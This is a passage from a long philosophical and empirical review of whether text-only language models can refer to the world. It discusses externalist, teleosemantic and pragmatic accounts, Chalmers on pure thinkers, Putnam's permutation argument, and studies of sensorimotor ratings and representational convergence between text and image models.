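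The second proposition covers cases where the model's answer and the human sources single out the same possible world. If the person's own experience also shows that this world is the actual one, the answer counts as knowledge. The paper calls the proof trivial.

Neither proposition is about reference. The authors drew the model's route without the experience arrow, so its absence is an assumption. The human route through written content does not use that arrow either. They also define the final step, interpretation, as the user's, so the framework cannot show that the output lacked meaning before the user read it. The framework also does not establish their claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model that refused every question would yield the empty set, which is a subset of every set, and so would never hallucinate by their definition.

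The case against reference therefore rests on the arguments that accompany the diagram. According to Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, a model learns that people say "Paris is the capital of France", but not that Paris is the capital of France. People connected these words with the city by seeing it, reading other people's accounts of it and being accountable for what they say about it. If one of the model's internal states tracks something in the world, they argue, it does so only because those people made the connection first.

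They apply the same reasoning to cameras and robots. In their framework, an image file is also human-made content, and a robot processes representations of sensor data instead of experiencing anything. But a person's brain also processes signals from the eyes. They need a reason to count one signal as experience and the other as content, and the diagram does not provide one.

### Words keep their history

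Defenders of text-only reference can accept that models borrow reference from people, because people also borrow it from one another. Externalism is the view that what a word refers to depends partly on causal and social links outside the speaker's head. Xie and Alanwar recount two classic arguments for it. Hilary Putnam pointed out that someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech can still use "elm" correctly, because other people in the community can tell them apart. Saul Kripke described how a name gets its reference when someone first gives it to a thing, and how speakers then pass the name on to one another.

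Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) apply this tradition to language models. The words in a corpus have histories that lead back to the things people were talking about. As Gubelmann summarises their argument, these histories let the words a model generates refer to real things. A model's "fever" descends from millions of uses by people who had fevers or treated them, whereas the same word traced in the sand by ants, by chance, would have no such history and would refer to nothing. On this view, the octopus's "coconut" could also refer to coconuts, however little the octopus knows about them.

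One difficulty is that Kripke also required each new speaker to intend to use the name as the previous speaker did. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet breaks the chain. It is unclear whether a language model intends anything. A defender could reply that training serves the same purpose as this intention, since it pushes the model towards using words as they are used in the corpus.

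A photocopy of a nurse's note is about the patient, but nobody thinks the photocopier has states that refer to patients. Models, unlike photocopiers, write sentences that no person has composed. Even so, the externalist argument from history applies most directly to the words in a model's output, and it leaves open whether anything inside the model is about the world.

### States with a function

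Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some of a model's internal states are about the world. They rely on teleosemantics, a family of theories according to which a state represents what selection or training has shaped it to carry information about. They give two conditions for reference in the published version of their paper.

1. The state stands in an appropriate causal-informational relation to something in the world.
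2. A history of selection has given the state the function of carrying that information.

The first condition is easy to meet, since every effect carries some information about its cause, as smoke does about fire. The second condition requires a function. On the standard account, a feature's function is the effect that explains why the feature has persisted. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because past hearts helped animals survive by pumping it. Functions also make error possible. Smoke has no function, so it cannot be wrong, but a cell in the visual cortex fails to perform its function when it responds to an illusory edge.

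Suppose a text-only model has an internal state that becomes active when a passage describes someone with a fever, even if the passage says only "burning up" or "39.2 this morning". The state meets the first condition indirectly, because patients' high temperatures caused nurses and relatives to write such passages, and the model trained on them.

Fine-tuning could satisfy the second condition. Developers ask judges which of two answers is more accurate, then adjust the model's parameters to make the preferred answers more probable. If the fever state helps the model give accurate answers, this training preserves or strengthens it. The state then persists because it carries information about fevers, and so acquires the function of carrying that information. If it later becomes active for a patient who is only flushed from exercise, it misrepresents that patient. Coelho Mollo and Millière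 stress that a model can make such mistakes and still refer.

They argue more tentatively that predicting the next token may sometimes be enough for reference, without fine-tuning. There are far more ways to describe situations than situations to describe, so a model that represents the situation can predict text more efficiently than one that memorises sentences. They find this most plausible in narrow domains with strict rules, such as board games, where researchers have found internal states that track the position on the board.

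The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod finds it odd that fine-tuning could determine whether a model refers to things, since fine-tuning contributes relatively little to what models can do. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that ability and meaning are separate, because many simple organisms have states that represent something, and a system could produce impressive outputs without any such states.

They accept that, on this view, a model could respond exactly as a fully trained model does without any of its states referring to anything. This would happen if an untrained model's random starting parameters happened to match those of the trained model, because no selection would have shaped its states. Even brief fine-tuning would begin to change this. On their account, then, no test of a model's answers could by itself show whether the model refers.

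A more serious worry is that judges reward answers they believe to be accurate. If most of them wrongly thought that 37.2 °C was a fever, training would favour a state that tracked their belief over one that tracked the illness. One could argue that the state's function was always to carry information about the judges. Similar puzzles arise for animals, and Coelho Mollo and Millière think that worries about exactly what a state represents are misguided once we treat these theories as scientific explanations. What the fever state represents may depend on how the judges reach their verdicts, which mostly follow patients' temperatures if the judges check the charts but are much more weakly linked to the patients if they guess.

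The teleosemantic and externalist accounts can also conflict. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's states may represent features of the world that do not match human concepts. For example, the history of the word "fever" connects it with raised temperature, but a model might write it because of a state that tracks some mixture of temperature, infection and the kinds of cases doctors write up. The word and the state would then be about different things.

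### Does the problem arise at all?

Gubelmann thinks there is no grounding problem to solve, because the problem assumes that words get their meaning by corresponding to objects. He prefers a pragmatic theory, in which meaning comes from a community's rules for using words. "This is a dog" means something because speakers have rules for when to say it, while "tkr br drkg" has no such rules. The rules leave patterns in text, and a model can learn the rules from those patterns without connecting each word to an object.

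He takes the success of language models as evidence for his theory, because Bender and Koller's theory predicted that models would be unable to do certain tasks. But externalism and teleosemantics do not predict such a limit either, so the models' success does not favour his theory over those two.

Gubelmann also saw no reason to suppose that language models contain symbols that need grounding. Harnad raised the grounding problem for theories in which the mind works by manipulating unconscious symbols, which Fodor called a language of thought. Nobody uses these symbols in public, so public rules cannot give them meaning. Fodor supposed that people have them because people can produce a potentially infinite number of sentences and their thoughts are related in systematic ways, as when they draw valid inferences. Gubelmann found no solid evidence of either ability in language models.

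That assessment is out of date because models have become much better at deduction. Gubelmann accepts that decisive reasons to posit such symbols would reopen the question, though better deduction alone may not be decisive. In any case, Coelho Mollo and Millière's question does not depend on symbols. We can still ask what the activity of an edge-detecting cell represents, even though the cell is not a symbol in a language of thought.

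Floridi, Jia and Tohmé object that a model does not take part in the practices Gubelmann describes. Gubelmann draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that speakers must be able to give reasons and answer for their claims. When an output gets a low reward in training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, but the model does not treat the reward as a reason, and the people who build and use it remain responsible for what it writes. This is a good objection to calling a model a full member of the community of speakers. It is a weaker objection to the claim that the model's words refer, because public rules could fix what a word refers to no matter who or what produces it.

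Harnad's objection applies to all these defences, although he wrote it in 2023 in response to Coelho Mollo and Millière's preprint. He says that a model's words mean something to readers, who have grounded them, but nothing to the model. An anonymous correspondent suggested to him that models are grounded indirectly, much as blind people learn about colour from what sighted people tell them. Harnad replied that grounding "cannot be indirect all the way down". He argued that blind people understand these descriptions because they have grounded enough other words through their own experience, whereas a text-only model has grounded none.

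This reply weakens one of Coelho Mollo and Millière's main examples. They point out that most people have never had contact with enriched uranium but can still think and talk about it. Harnad can agree, because those people have handled metal, felt heat and learned many other words directly. The example shows that a particular word can refer without direct contact, but not that every word in a system could do so at once.

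Whether a system trained only on text can refer to things in the world depends on what reference requires. Under the causal theories, it requires a chain that leads back to the thing, and every link before the model can be a person. Harnad requires the system itself to be able to recognise and handle the things that enough of its words name. I find the causal theories persuasive for the words in a model's output, and plausible for the internal states that accurate answers depend on. These theories do not show that the words mean anything to the model, and Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that they do.

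### People as part of the channel

If a text-only model does refer to things, it does so partly through people, such as the nurse who writes up a feverish patient. In fine-tuning, people also judge which answers are accurate, and so help determine which of the model's states training keeps.

Nurses sometimes write down the wrong number, so their records don't meet Dretske's definition of information, which requires a signal to make a fact certain. Coelho Mollo and Millière's first condition requires only a causal correlation, which text can provide despite such mistakes. A corpus can therefore give a model's word "fever" its reference even if the corpus is an unreliable guide to any particular patient.

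Harnad's original worry was that symbols have meaning only while a person interprets them, but inherited reference depends on people in a different way. On the teleosemantic account, the model's fever state would still be about fevers if nobody read its output again, because the state's history would not change. But if people stopped writing, a text-only model would get no information about later patients or new diseases. It would also have trouble detecting differences that nobody had put into words, such as a smell on a patient's breath, unless it could infer them from something people did record.

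Neither of Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions requires people to fill these roles, and simply adding a robot body does not replace them. In SayCan, a language model breaks instructions into steps that a robot carries out, but the robot's successes and failures never change the language model. By their account, the model's states gain no new reference from the robot. Newer vision-language-action models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, train on images, language and records of a robot's movements. Training preserves some of their internal states because those states help the robot act successfully on objects. People still build the cameras and set the tasks, but part of the information comes from the objects without anyone describing them first.

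## What could a mind without senses think about?

A text-only model has no eyes or hands, but it still receives words from people who have them. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), the philosopher David Chalmers considers the more extreme case of a mind that has never received anything from outside. He argues that such a mind is possible and could think about a good deal, though much less than people can.

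### The case for a pure thinker

Chalmers responds to the argument that language models cannot think because genuine thought requires senses, which they lack. The argument depends on what he calls the sense-thought thesis, which says that, necessarily, a being that thinks at some time was able to sense at that time or earlier. The words "or earlier" allow for someone who goes on thinking after losing every sense. The thesis covers all possible thinkers, including machines, whereas most of the historical debate was about people. Aristotle and Aquinas thought that people need senses in order to think, but that God and angels do not.

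The best-known example of thought without sensing comes from the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna. He imagined a man who comes into existence fully grown, floating in empty space, unable to see and with his limbs spread so that they do not touch. Avicenna held that this man would affirm his own existence without affirming that he had limbs or that anything existed outside him. He used the example to argue that the self is distinct from the body.

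The floating man still has senses but isn't using them. Chalmers therefore defines a pure thinker as a being that can think but has never been able to sense and has no mental imagery. He knows of no human example, and he expects that a person born without any senses would never develop thought. He still argues, in three steps, that a pure thinker is possible.

1. We can imagine a pure thinker without contradiction. It might be a machine with no inputs or outputs that judges that one plus one is two, then proves that there are infinitely many primes.
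2. Whatever we can imagine in this way is possible, unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise (a "defeater").
3. None of the proposed defeaters works.

The main candidates for a defeater are sweeping versions of theories that Chalmers accepts in a modest form.

- Strong concept empiricism holds that every concept consists partly of sensory representations. This is plausible for "red" but much less so for "two". Chalmers reads the psychological evidence as favouring non-sensory representations in abstract domains such as mathematics. Even Lawrence Barsalou, a leading defender of the strong view for people, allows that AI systems might have concepts of another kind.
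- Strong externalism holds that all thought consists partly of relations to the thinker's surroundings. The standard externalist arguments make this plausible for "water", but they give no reason to think that a being needs surroundings to judge that two plus two is four.
- Strong embodiment holds that all thought partly consists of bodily processes. Arithmetic may require mental action, but it is hard to see why it would require limbs.

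Chalmers also considers whether thinking might have a hidden nature, just as water turned out to be H₂O. Scientists might discover that all human thinking involves some state that requires senses. A machine without that state would then only be "schminking". He replies that schminking would be about as good as thinking for most purposes.

The first step is easier to resist than he suggests. Anyone can imagine a sealed machine whose circuits run through the steps of a proof. But to imagine it making a judgement about primes is to assume that its states are about primes, and Harnad's question is what could make them about primes.

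### What it could think, and what language adds

Chalmers then asks which concepts a pure thinker could have, and how many more it would gain if it could also read and write. He calls this second being a pure thinker/talker. It receives words directly as digital input, much as a language model does, and has no other senses. He doesn't claim that any actual language model is one.

| Concepts | Pure thinker | Pure thinker/talker |
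|---|---|---|
| Logic and arithmetic ("and", "two") | Yes | Yes |
| Self and thought ("I", "judge") | Yes | Yes |
| Cause, law, object, truth | Yes | Yes |
| Space | Arguably only its mathematical structure | Arguably the same |
| Sensations ("red", "painful", "loud") | Partial | Partial, with help from other speakers |
| Bodily action ("walking", "dancing") | Partial | Partial, with help from other speakers |
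| "This" and "that" | Its own thoughts, at most | Also words it receives, and things other speakers point out |
| Individuals and substances ("Obama", "water") | Arguably only by description | Yes |

A pure thinker could think about more than itself. It could think that another thinker exists, or that something causes its own thoughts. It could even consider a scientific hypothesis, such as that there are three quantities related by a certain law. If it could observe its own thoughts, it might develop a small science to explain their patterns. Beyond that, it could only speculate about the world.

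Chalmers calls such beings "structuralist thinkers", because they could grasp how things outside them are related but not what those things are like. He compares them to Mary, a scientist in a well-known thought experiment who knows every physical fact about colour but has never seen red, because she has spent her life in a black-and-white room.

Language helps most with individuals. A pure thinker/talker that received sentences about Barack Obama's presidency and birthplace could begin to think about Obama, because he is one of the causes of those sentences. Defenders of text-only models make this externalist argument about reference. The thinker/talker could also refer to something that another speaker had picked out by pointing. If a nurse typed "that patient is hungry", the thinker/talker could reply about the same patient without having seen anyone.

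Text would also give a mind without senses evidence about structure. In *Can Large Language Models Think?* (2023), Chalmers imagines training a model on a huge number of questions and answers about the New York subway, such as how many stops separate two stations on a given line. A good model could work out the network from these. But he thinks that while text can feasibly serve as evidence of meaning, it can't determine meaning on its own, because many interpretations fit the same text.

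### Three patients and two ways to name them

Putnam's permutation argument explains why so many interpretations fit. Suppose a ward has three patients.

| Bed | Temperature | Age |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.0 °C | 30 |
| 2 | 38.0 °C | 70 |
| 3 | 37.0 °C | 50 |

The ward's record lists the patients as Ada, Ben and Cy. It contains three statements: Ada is hotter than Ben, Ben is hotter than Cy, and Ada is hotter than Cy. The table below shows two ways to connect these words with the ward. In the third row, (1, 2) means that the relation holds from the patient in bed 1 to the patient in bed 2.

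| Expression | First assignment | Second assignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Ada", "Ben", "Cy" | Beds 1, 2, 3 | Beds 2, 3, 1 |
| "is hotter than" | (1, 2), (1, 3), (2, 3) | (2, 3), (2, 1), (3, 1) |
| What the pairs have in common | The first patient is hotter | The first patient is older |

All three sentences are true under both assignments. Under the second, "Ada is hotter than Ben" is about the patients in beds 2 and 3, and is true because the patient in bed 2 is older. "Ben is hotter than Ada" is false under both. Every other sentence we can build from these words with "not", "and" or "everyone" also has the same truth value under both, because the second assignment changes which patients the names refer to and which pairs of patients "hotter than" applies to in matching ways. A reader could not work out which assignment was right from any amount of such text.

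The argument works without the ages, which only make the second assignment easier to describe. In logic, any set of pairs counts as a relation, so each of the six ways to give three names to three patients yields an assignment that works. Putnam applied the same method to whole languages. In an example from PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument*, "cat" stands for cherries, and what the other words stand for changes to match. Putnam was attacking metaphysical realism, roughly the view that the world is as it is whatever anyone thinks or says about it. He thought this view led to the absurd conclusion that people's words have no definite reference.

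In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a related objection to Bertrand Russell's claim that people know only the structure of the physical world. Suppose we remove the names and the word "hotter" from the record. We are left with three things and some relation that orders them from first to last. This description fits the patients, but it also fits any three teacups, because we can always list the pairs that put them in order. All we can now learn from the record is that at least three things exist. Russell wrote to Newman that he was "somewhat ashamed" not to have noticed the problem.

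The objection depends on how much we remove. Lutz (2017) distinguishes two readings of Russell in *Newman’s Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman’s Objection!* On the first, we know only that some relations or other have a certain structure, which tells us no more than how many objects there are. On the second, we know the structure of the actual relations between things, which is far from trivial. Votsis also defends Russell in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, and argues that structural knowledge seems to be the most that people can hope for.

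Chalmers's pure thinker avoids Newman's objection if its concept of a law is about laws. The hypothesis that a law relates three quantities is stronger than the hypothesis that three things exist, since an arbitrary list of pairs is not a law. But Putnam's argument also applies to the word "law", so something has to connect at least a few of the thinker's concepts with one thing rather than another.

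### What could settle the reference?

Causal links are the obvious candidate for what fixes a name's reference, since the name "Ada" has a history that leads back to the patient in bed 1. Putnam replied that this is "just more theory". If we add the sentence "names refer to what causes their use" to the record, we can reinterpret "causes" along with everything else. Chalmers disagrees in *Twentieth Excursus*, arguing that a causal constraint would work because the causal link exists, whether or not any speaker has a sentence about it.

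A word does not always refer to what causes people to use it. Chalmers, in *Structuralism as a Response to Skepticism*, gives the example of "phlogiston", a substance that chemists once believed was released by burning things. The removal of oxygen may have caused them to use the word, but they were not referring to that removal. A causal link also helps a pure thinker/talker much more than a pure thinker, which receives nothing from outside itself.

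The philosopher David Lewis proposed that words tend to refer to natural properties, meaning those closest to fundamental physics. According to *From the Aufbau*, Rudolf Carnap had earlier tried something similar by restricting his descriptions to "founded" relations, the kind that people can experience. On the ward, naturalness can rule out only two of the six assignments, because the other four correspond to "hotter", "cooler", "older" and "younger", which are all fairly natural. A longer record would help. If it also included Ada cooling down after a dose of paracetamol, an interpretation in terms of age would be much harder to maintain. Naturalness should therefore rule out more interpretations for a system with a vast and varied corpus than for one with a few sentences.

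Chalmers doubts that naturalness does much by itself to determine what a word refers to. "Gold" refers to the element rather than a mixture of gold and fool's gold, but well-informed speakers would choose the element anyway. If naturalness could override their judgment, "Europe" might refer to a neat rectangle on the map. He gives naturalness at most a limited role, such as breaking ties.

Chalmers's own proposal relies on experience. *Inferentialism, Australian-Style* divides concepts into two tiers. A small first tier, which includes "red", gets its content from perception. Concepts in the second tier get their content from how the thinker reasons with them, as "and" does from the inferences it permits. Chalmers concedes that if reasoning alone determined content, we could swap the contents of many concepts, as we swapped the patients. The first tier prevents this by holding some contents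 fixed.

This is a difficulty for the pure thinker, which lacks nearly all of the first tier. On Chalmers's account, the only first-tier concepts it has may be those of consciousness and of its own thoughts. He suggests that very general patterns of reasoning could determine what "cause", "law" and the concepts of arithmetic refer to, but says he has no detailed account of how.

Even in arithmetic, a person's answers may not settle what they mean. Suppose someone answers "5" when asked for 65 + 78. They may mean addition and have made a mistake, or they may mean an odd operation that gives 5 for those numbers. Kripke pointed out that their habits of answering could be the same in both cases. Chalmers replies that they might mean addition because it is the more natural operation, or that what someone means may depend on how they ought to reason as well as on how they do.

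Chalmers makes a good case that senses are not a general requirement for thought, but he has not shown what would make a pure thinker's thoughts about the outside world refer to one thing rather than another. Giving the thinker language answers much of this worry, because language links it causally to particular people and things.

### Does a grounded system have to feel anything?

Chalmers proposes that consciousness, by which he means subjective experience, plays a role in reference. Grounding and consciousness are still separate questions, and Harnad and Chalmers disagree about how they are related.

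Harnad thinks grounding is necessary for meaning but not sufficient. In *Unfelt Grounding* (2018), he writes that it feels like something to say "That hurt" and mean it, and that this feeling makes the words "meant" rather than "just grounded". He doubts that a robot could pass T3, the robotic Turing test, without feeling anything, but admits he cannot explain why it would need to feel. This is a case of what Chalmers called the hard problem of explaining why physical processes come with experience at all. Harnad adds that the problem would remain even if a god assured us that the robot did feel, since we still wouldn't know how or why.

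William Robinson disputes this in the comments on Harnad's *Minds, Brains and Turing* (2011). He imagines a robot that feels nothing but has done his shopping for years and correctly reports that it has connected his new speakers. Robinson finds it implausible that the robot doesn't know what "speaker" means. He thinks feelings matter to whether we owe the robot moral concern, but not to whether its words have meaning. Harnad disagrees because he uses "understanding" to mean the ability to do what people do, combined with feeling.

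Part of this dispute is about what "understanding" means. In *Do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* (2023), Chalmers distinguishes behaving as if one understands from experiencing as if one understands. Robinson's robot behaves as if it understands but lacks the experience. It is not clear that there is any further fact about whether it "really" understands.

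In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, Chalmers (2023) also denies that consciousness needs senses, and suggests that a system without them might have conscious thoughts but no sensory or bodily experience. Attaching a camera would not guarantee sensory experience. A model receives an image file as a string of numbers, and software could turn the same image into text that a text-only model would process in much the same way. Chalmers finds it puzzling that such a small difference could decide whether a system has visual experience. He leans towards thinking that, if models can have sensory experiences at all, a text-only model could have them when processing a suitable text version of an image.

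Harnad is far more confident that language models feel nothing. In *A mortal, brainstorming with two superhuman LLMs* (2026), he says he is as sure of this as he is that people and most animals do feel. He bases this on empathy, guided by a precautionary principle, rather than on any theory. Claude, one of the two models in the dialogue, objected that human empathy evolved when only people could hold a conversation, so it may wrongly attribute feeling to chatbots or wrongly deny it. Harnad repeated his charge that language models cheat, since their words come from people who do feel. That is a good reason to discount what a model says about its feelings, but it is not evidence that the model has none.

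We can therefore infer little about a system's moral status from whether it is grounded. Chalmers holds that any conscious being has moral status, including fish if they are conscious. On this view, Robinson's robot would have none despite its excellent grounding, while a conscious pure thinker would have it without sensory grounding. It is less clear what could harm a pure thinker. The philosopher Catherine Wilson says that Descartes's disembodied souls would feel neither pain nor pleasure.

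Researchers could test how far a robot's understanding depends on its senses by building one that passes T3 and then removing its sensors one at a time. Harnad thinks they would need a working T3 robot before they could run this test, but he says that even contemplating blinding one raises a moral question.

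## What do models learn about the physical world from text, and what do images add?

Researchers can compare models trained only on text with models also trained on images, though nobody can yet remove a T3 robot's sensors one at a time. They have looked at how the models rate words and arrange words and pictures internally, and how well they answer questions about what is in a picture.

### How models rate words

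Chalmers expects a mind without senses to have only part of the concept "red" or "walking". Xu, Peng and colleagues looked for a similar gap in language models by giving them questionnaires that psychologists had given to people (*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, 2025).

One set of human ratings came from 829 people and has seven scales that are not about any particular sense or movement, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine a thing is. The other came from 3,500 people, who rated how much they experience a thing through each of six senses (including sensations inside the body) and through actions of each of five body parts. Together, the two sets have 18 scales, and they share about 4,442 words.

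People disagree about such ratings, so Xu and colleagues compared each model's agreement with people to people's agreement with one another. For each scale, they correlated the model's ratings with those of individual people, and people's ratings with one another's. They counted the model as matching people when its correlations were not detectably lower than those between people.

| Model | Training data | Matches on other scales | Matches on senses | Matches on movement |
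|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 5 |
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| PaLM 2 | Text | 2 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| All four | | 16 of 28 | 4 of 24 | 2 of 20 |

A shortage of data cannot explain the low counts on the right. The researchers had far fewer pairs of people to compare on the sensory and motor scales, but that makes a model's shortfall harder to detect and a match more likely. GPT-4 still did well on a few of these scales. On vision, touch, and actions of the hand and arm, it agreed with individual people somewhat more than they agreed with one another.

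Movement may be hard to learn from text because people seldom describe it. Few writers mention what their torso does when they sit down. Xu and colleagues also suggest that knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations, which matters because better descriptions would help only if the first is right.

Training on images seems to have helped. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales that correlate with vision in people's ratings, and this correlation accounts for about 70 percent of the variation in improvement across the 18 scales. For Gemini and PaLM 2, the figure is 26 percent. But the models in each pair also differ in other ways, and their developers disclose little about the training. DeepSeek-V3, a later text-only model, did about as well as GPT-4, so better training on text may account for part of the improvement.

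The GPT ratings date from mid-2023, and several generations of models have appeared since. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, including colour, touch, self-motion, emotion and morality. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings, compared with about 0.87 expected between two groups of people. Larger models did better. The words and scales differ from those of Xu and colleagues, so the scores are not directly comparable, but newer models are clearly good at this task. Sensory ratings may still lag behind, since those of two small models that the researchers examined more closely stayed far below the human level.

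The same models did much worse when they had to produce words freely. When asked what an abstract noun such as "art" brings to mind, people might list a painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. The researchers sorted the answers into four categories: senses and movement, feelings and other internal states, social content, and verbal associations. Models gave more verbal associations and fewer feelings than people did. They also drew on the senses for different nouns. Across 293 nouns, no model's pattern had an average correlation above 0.38 with the human pattern, and larger models did no better.

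The human benchmark for this task, about 0.97, is very demanding because it compares the averages of two groups. One person who answered ten times, as each model did, would presumably fall well short of it too. Training models to be assistants also explains part of the gap, since versions without that training were moderately closer to people. Even so, models resembled one another much more than they resembled people. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models can recover a word's sensory and emotional aspects when asked about them, but do not use them as people do when producing words.

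### What a rating can show

When Xu and colleagues asked the models how much they experience things through the senses, the models kept replying that they had no body, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience them instead. A model's rating is therefore a prediction about people, just as someone who has never heard thunder can predict that others will rate it high for hearing.

Fine-tuning on human ratings can bring a model's sensorimotor ratings closer to people's without giving the model any new contact with the world. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini on people's sensory and motor ratings of English words. The correlation between how the model and people arranged a test set of words by similarity rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings also raised the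 correlation for English words, to 0.58.

Low scores are also hard to interpret, because a model may have information about a word and fail to use it in a particular format. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini's ratings for vision had a slightly negative correlation with people's, although the model accepts images. Fine-tuning it on questions and answers about the same kind of knowledge, instead of on ratings, barely improved its ratings.

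Rating studies can therefore show which facts about human experience a model has learned, and whether it uses them in a given task. They do not test whether the model could recognise a flower, as Harnad would require. They also do not show how training shaped the model's internal states, which is what matters to Coelho Mollo and Millière.

### People born blind

Like language models, people who have never seen learn about colour from other people's words. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which people with little or no sight from birth represent colour concepts much as sighted people do. Xie and Alanwar report that blind people's knowledge of how animals look agrees with sighted people's on most points, but that they learn colour least well. These findings are compatible, because someone can know that orange is closer to red than to blue without knowing which animals are orange.

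Blind people also have other senses, which overlap with vision. They can learn the shape of a cup by touch, for example. Their success therefore does not show what language could teach a learner with no senses at all. Harnad gave a similar reply about blind people and colour. Blind people also manage with much less language than models do. By Xie and Alanwar's figures, a person has taken in between 30 million and 400 million words by the age of 20, while a large language model trains on a thousand to a hundred thousand times as many.

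In 2021 Abdou and colleagues found that the distances between colour words in text-only language models closely matched how similar the colours look to people. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) reproduced this result in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* and got roughly the same arrangement by counting which colours occur together in photographs. The finding was striking when models were small, but researchers have now also recovered positions in space and time from the internal states of language models. The debate is now about whether text and images lead to the same representation of everything else.

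### Do text and images lead to the same representation?

Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks that learn from different kinds of data converge on one statistical model of the world as they get larger and train on more tasks. They called this model the platonic representation, after Plato's idea of a reality behind what the senses show.

The researchers tested the hypothesis by comparing a model that takes only pictures with one that takes only text. They used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that the image model placed closest to it. They did the same with the captions and the language model. The score is the fraction of the ten neighbours that the two models share. For example, suppose we look at only two neighbours. If the image model puts a thermometer next to a syringe and a pen, and the language model puts the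 thermometer's caption next to those of a syringe and a fever chart, they share one neighbour of two and the score is 0.5. With ten neighbours, unrelated models would score about 0.01.

Language models that were better at predicting text scored higher, but the highest score was only 0.16, which means the models shared an average of between one and two neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was weak agreement or strong agreement with some noise.

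They also explained why convergence might happen. Some learning methods place things according to how often they occur together, compared with how often they would by chance:

similarity of a and b = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ],

up to a constant. Say thermometers and beds each appear in 10 percent of scenes, and appear together in 3 percent. Chance would give 1 percent, so their similarity is log 3. If every scene produced exactly one photograph and one caption, with nothing lost, a learner would get log 3 from either. Every other pair would agree too, so the two learners would end up with the same arrangement.

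Real captions leave out most of what is in a picture. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves a related theorem about when separately trained models learn the same representation up to a rotation, so that one model's arrangement of points can be rotated to fit the other's. The theorem requires that both kinds of data show the same world and that the examples paired in training come from the same states of that world. This suggests why language models agree with vision only in part. A small text model with a different training method scored 0.184 for agreement with vision, while a language model several hundred times larger scored 0.154. But the small model had trained on text accompanying 940 million web images, so people had already chosen the words to go with pictures.

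Later tests have narrowed the hypothesis considerably. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) used a larger collection of pictures. Among 1,024 pictures, a model may match a picture with one that is only loosely related because there is nothing closer. Among millions, an image model can match a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model matches the car's caption with that of another car of the same make. With 15 million pictures, the score between image and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of image models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 at that size, so the size of the collection does not explain the fall.

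Agreement between image and language models held steady when Koepke and colleagues enlarged the neighbourhood to one percent of the collection. The models thus group items into similar broad categories but rank the items within them differently. Longer captions increased agreement only up to a few hundred words, which suggests that missing description does not fully explain the difference. They also found that, among recent language models, better performance on reasoning tests no longer came with higher agreement.

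Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that the trend does continue for newer models if the captions are clean and informative. With detailed captions written by people, language models that did better on a general knowledge test agreed more with vision models, even after the researchers cut the captions to a tenth of their length. Agreement scores exceeded 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. These tests again used 1,024 pictures, so they measure the broad agreement that Koepke and colleagues also found.

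Some of the original evidence for convergence came from how researchers measured similarity. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that on several measures larger models look more alike by chance, because their vectors are longer and their extra layers give a search for the best-matching pair more tries. They corrected for this by measuring the scores that shuffled captions produced. After the correction, most of the convergence in overall arrangement disappeared, but agreement about which things are neighbours survived. In a comparison among language models, *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a similarity score of 0.864 for models with random parameters and 0.612 for trained ones. The random models had learned nothing, so their high score must come from how people designed them.

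Text therefore carries a good deal of information about which kinds of things are alike in pictures, but much less about finer differences. This is evidence about structure, and we saw with the three patients that structure alone does not determine what a name refers to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also argues that similarity may be only a chance correlation unless something determines what a representation is about. Both kinds of model also learn from data shaped by people, who decide what to photograph and what to write about.

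Shared structure could still make it easier to connect words with things later. Huh and colleagues mention children born blind who gained sight and quickly learned to match what they saw with shapes they knew by touch. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports a comparable experiment with models. The researchers took the vector for a word from a text-only model, rotated it, and added it to the representation of one image region inside a model that takes both images and text. The second model then named a different object in that region. A vector learned from text can therefore function as a visual one, which is stronger evidence of shared structure than a similarity score. But the researchers had to fit the rotation using words, and the second model had already learned to connect words with images.

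### How a model connects a word with a scene

In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that make this connection. They trained small models from scratch on transcripts of children and parents talking, with notes about what was going on. They gave each word two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech, so the model began with no sign that "book" in a note had anything to do with "book" in speech.

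The researchers then gave the model a note such as "child asked for a new book", followed by the speech "I love this", and measured how strongly it predicted the spoken word "book". They compared this with its prediction when the note mentioned a toy instead. The difference, their measure of grounding, grew during training, and how often the two tokens had occurred near each other explained less and less of it.

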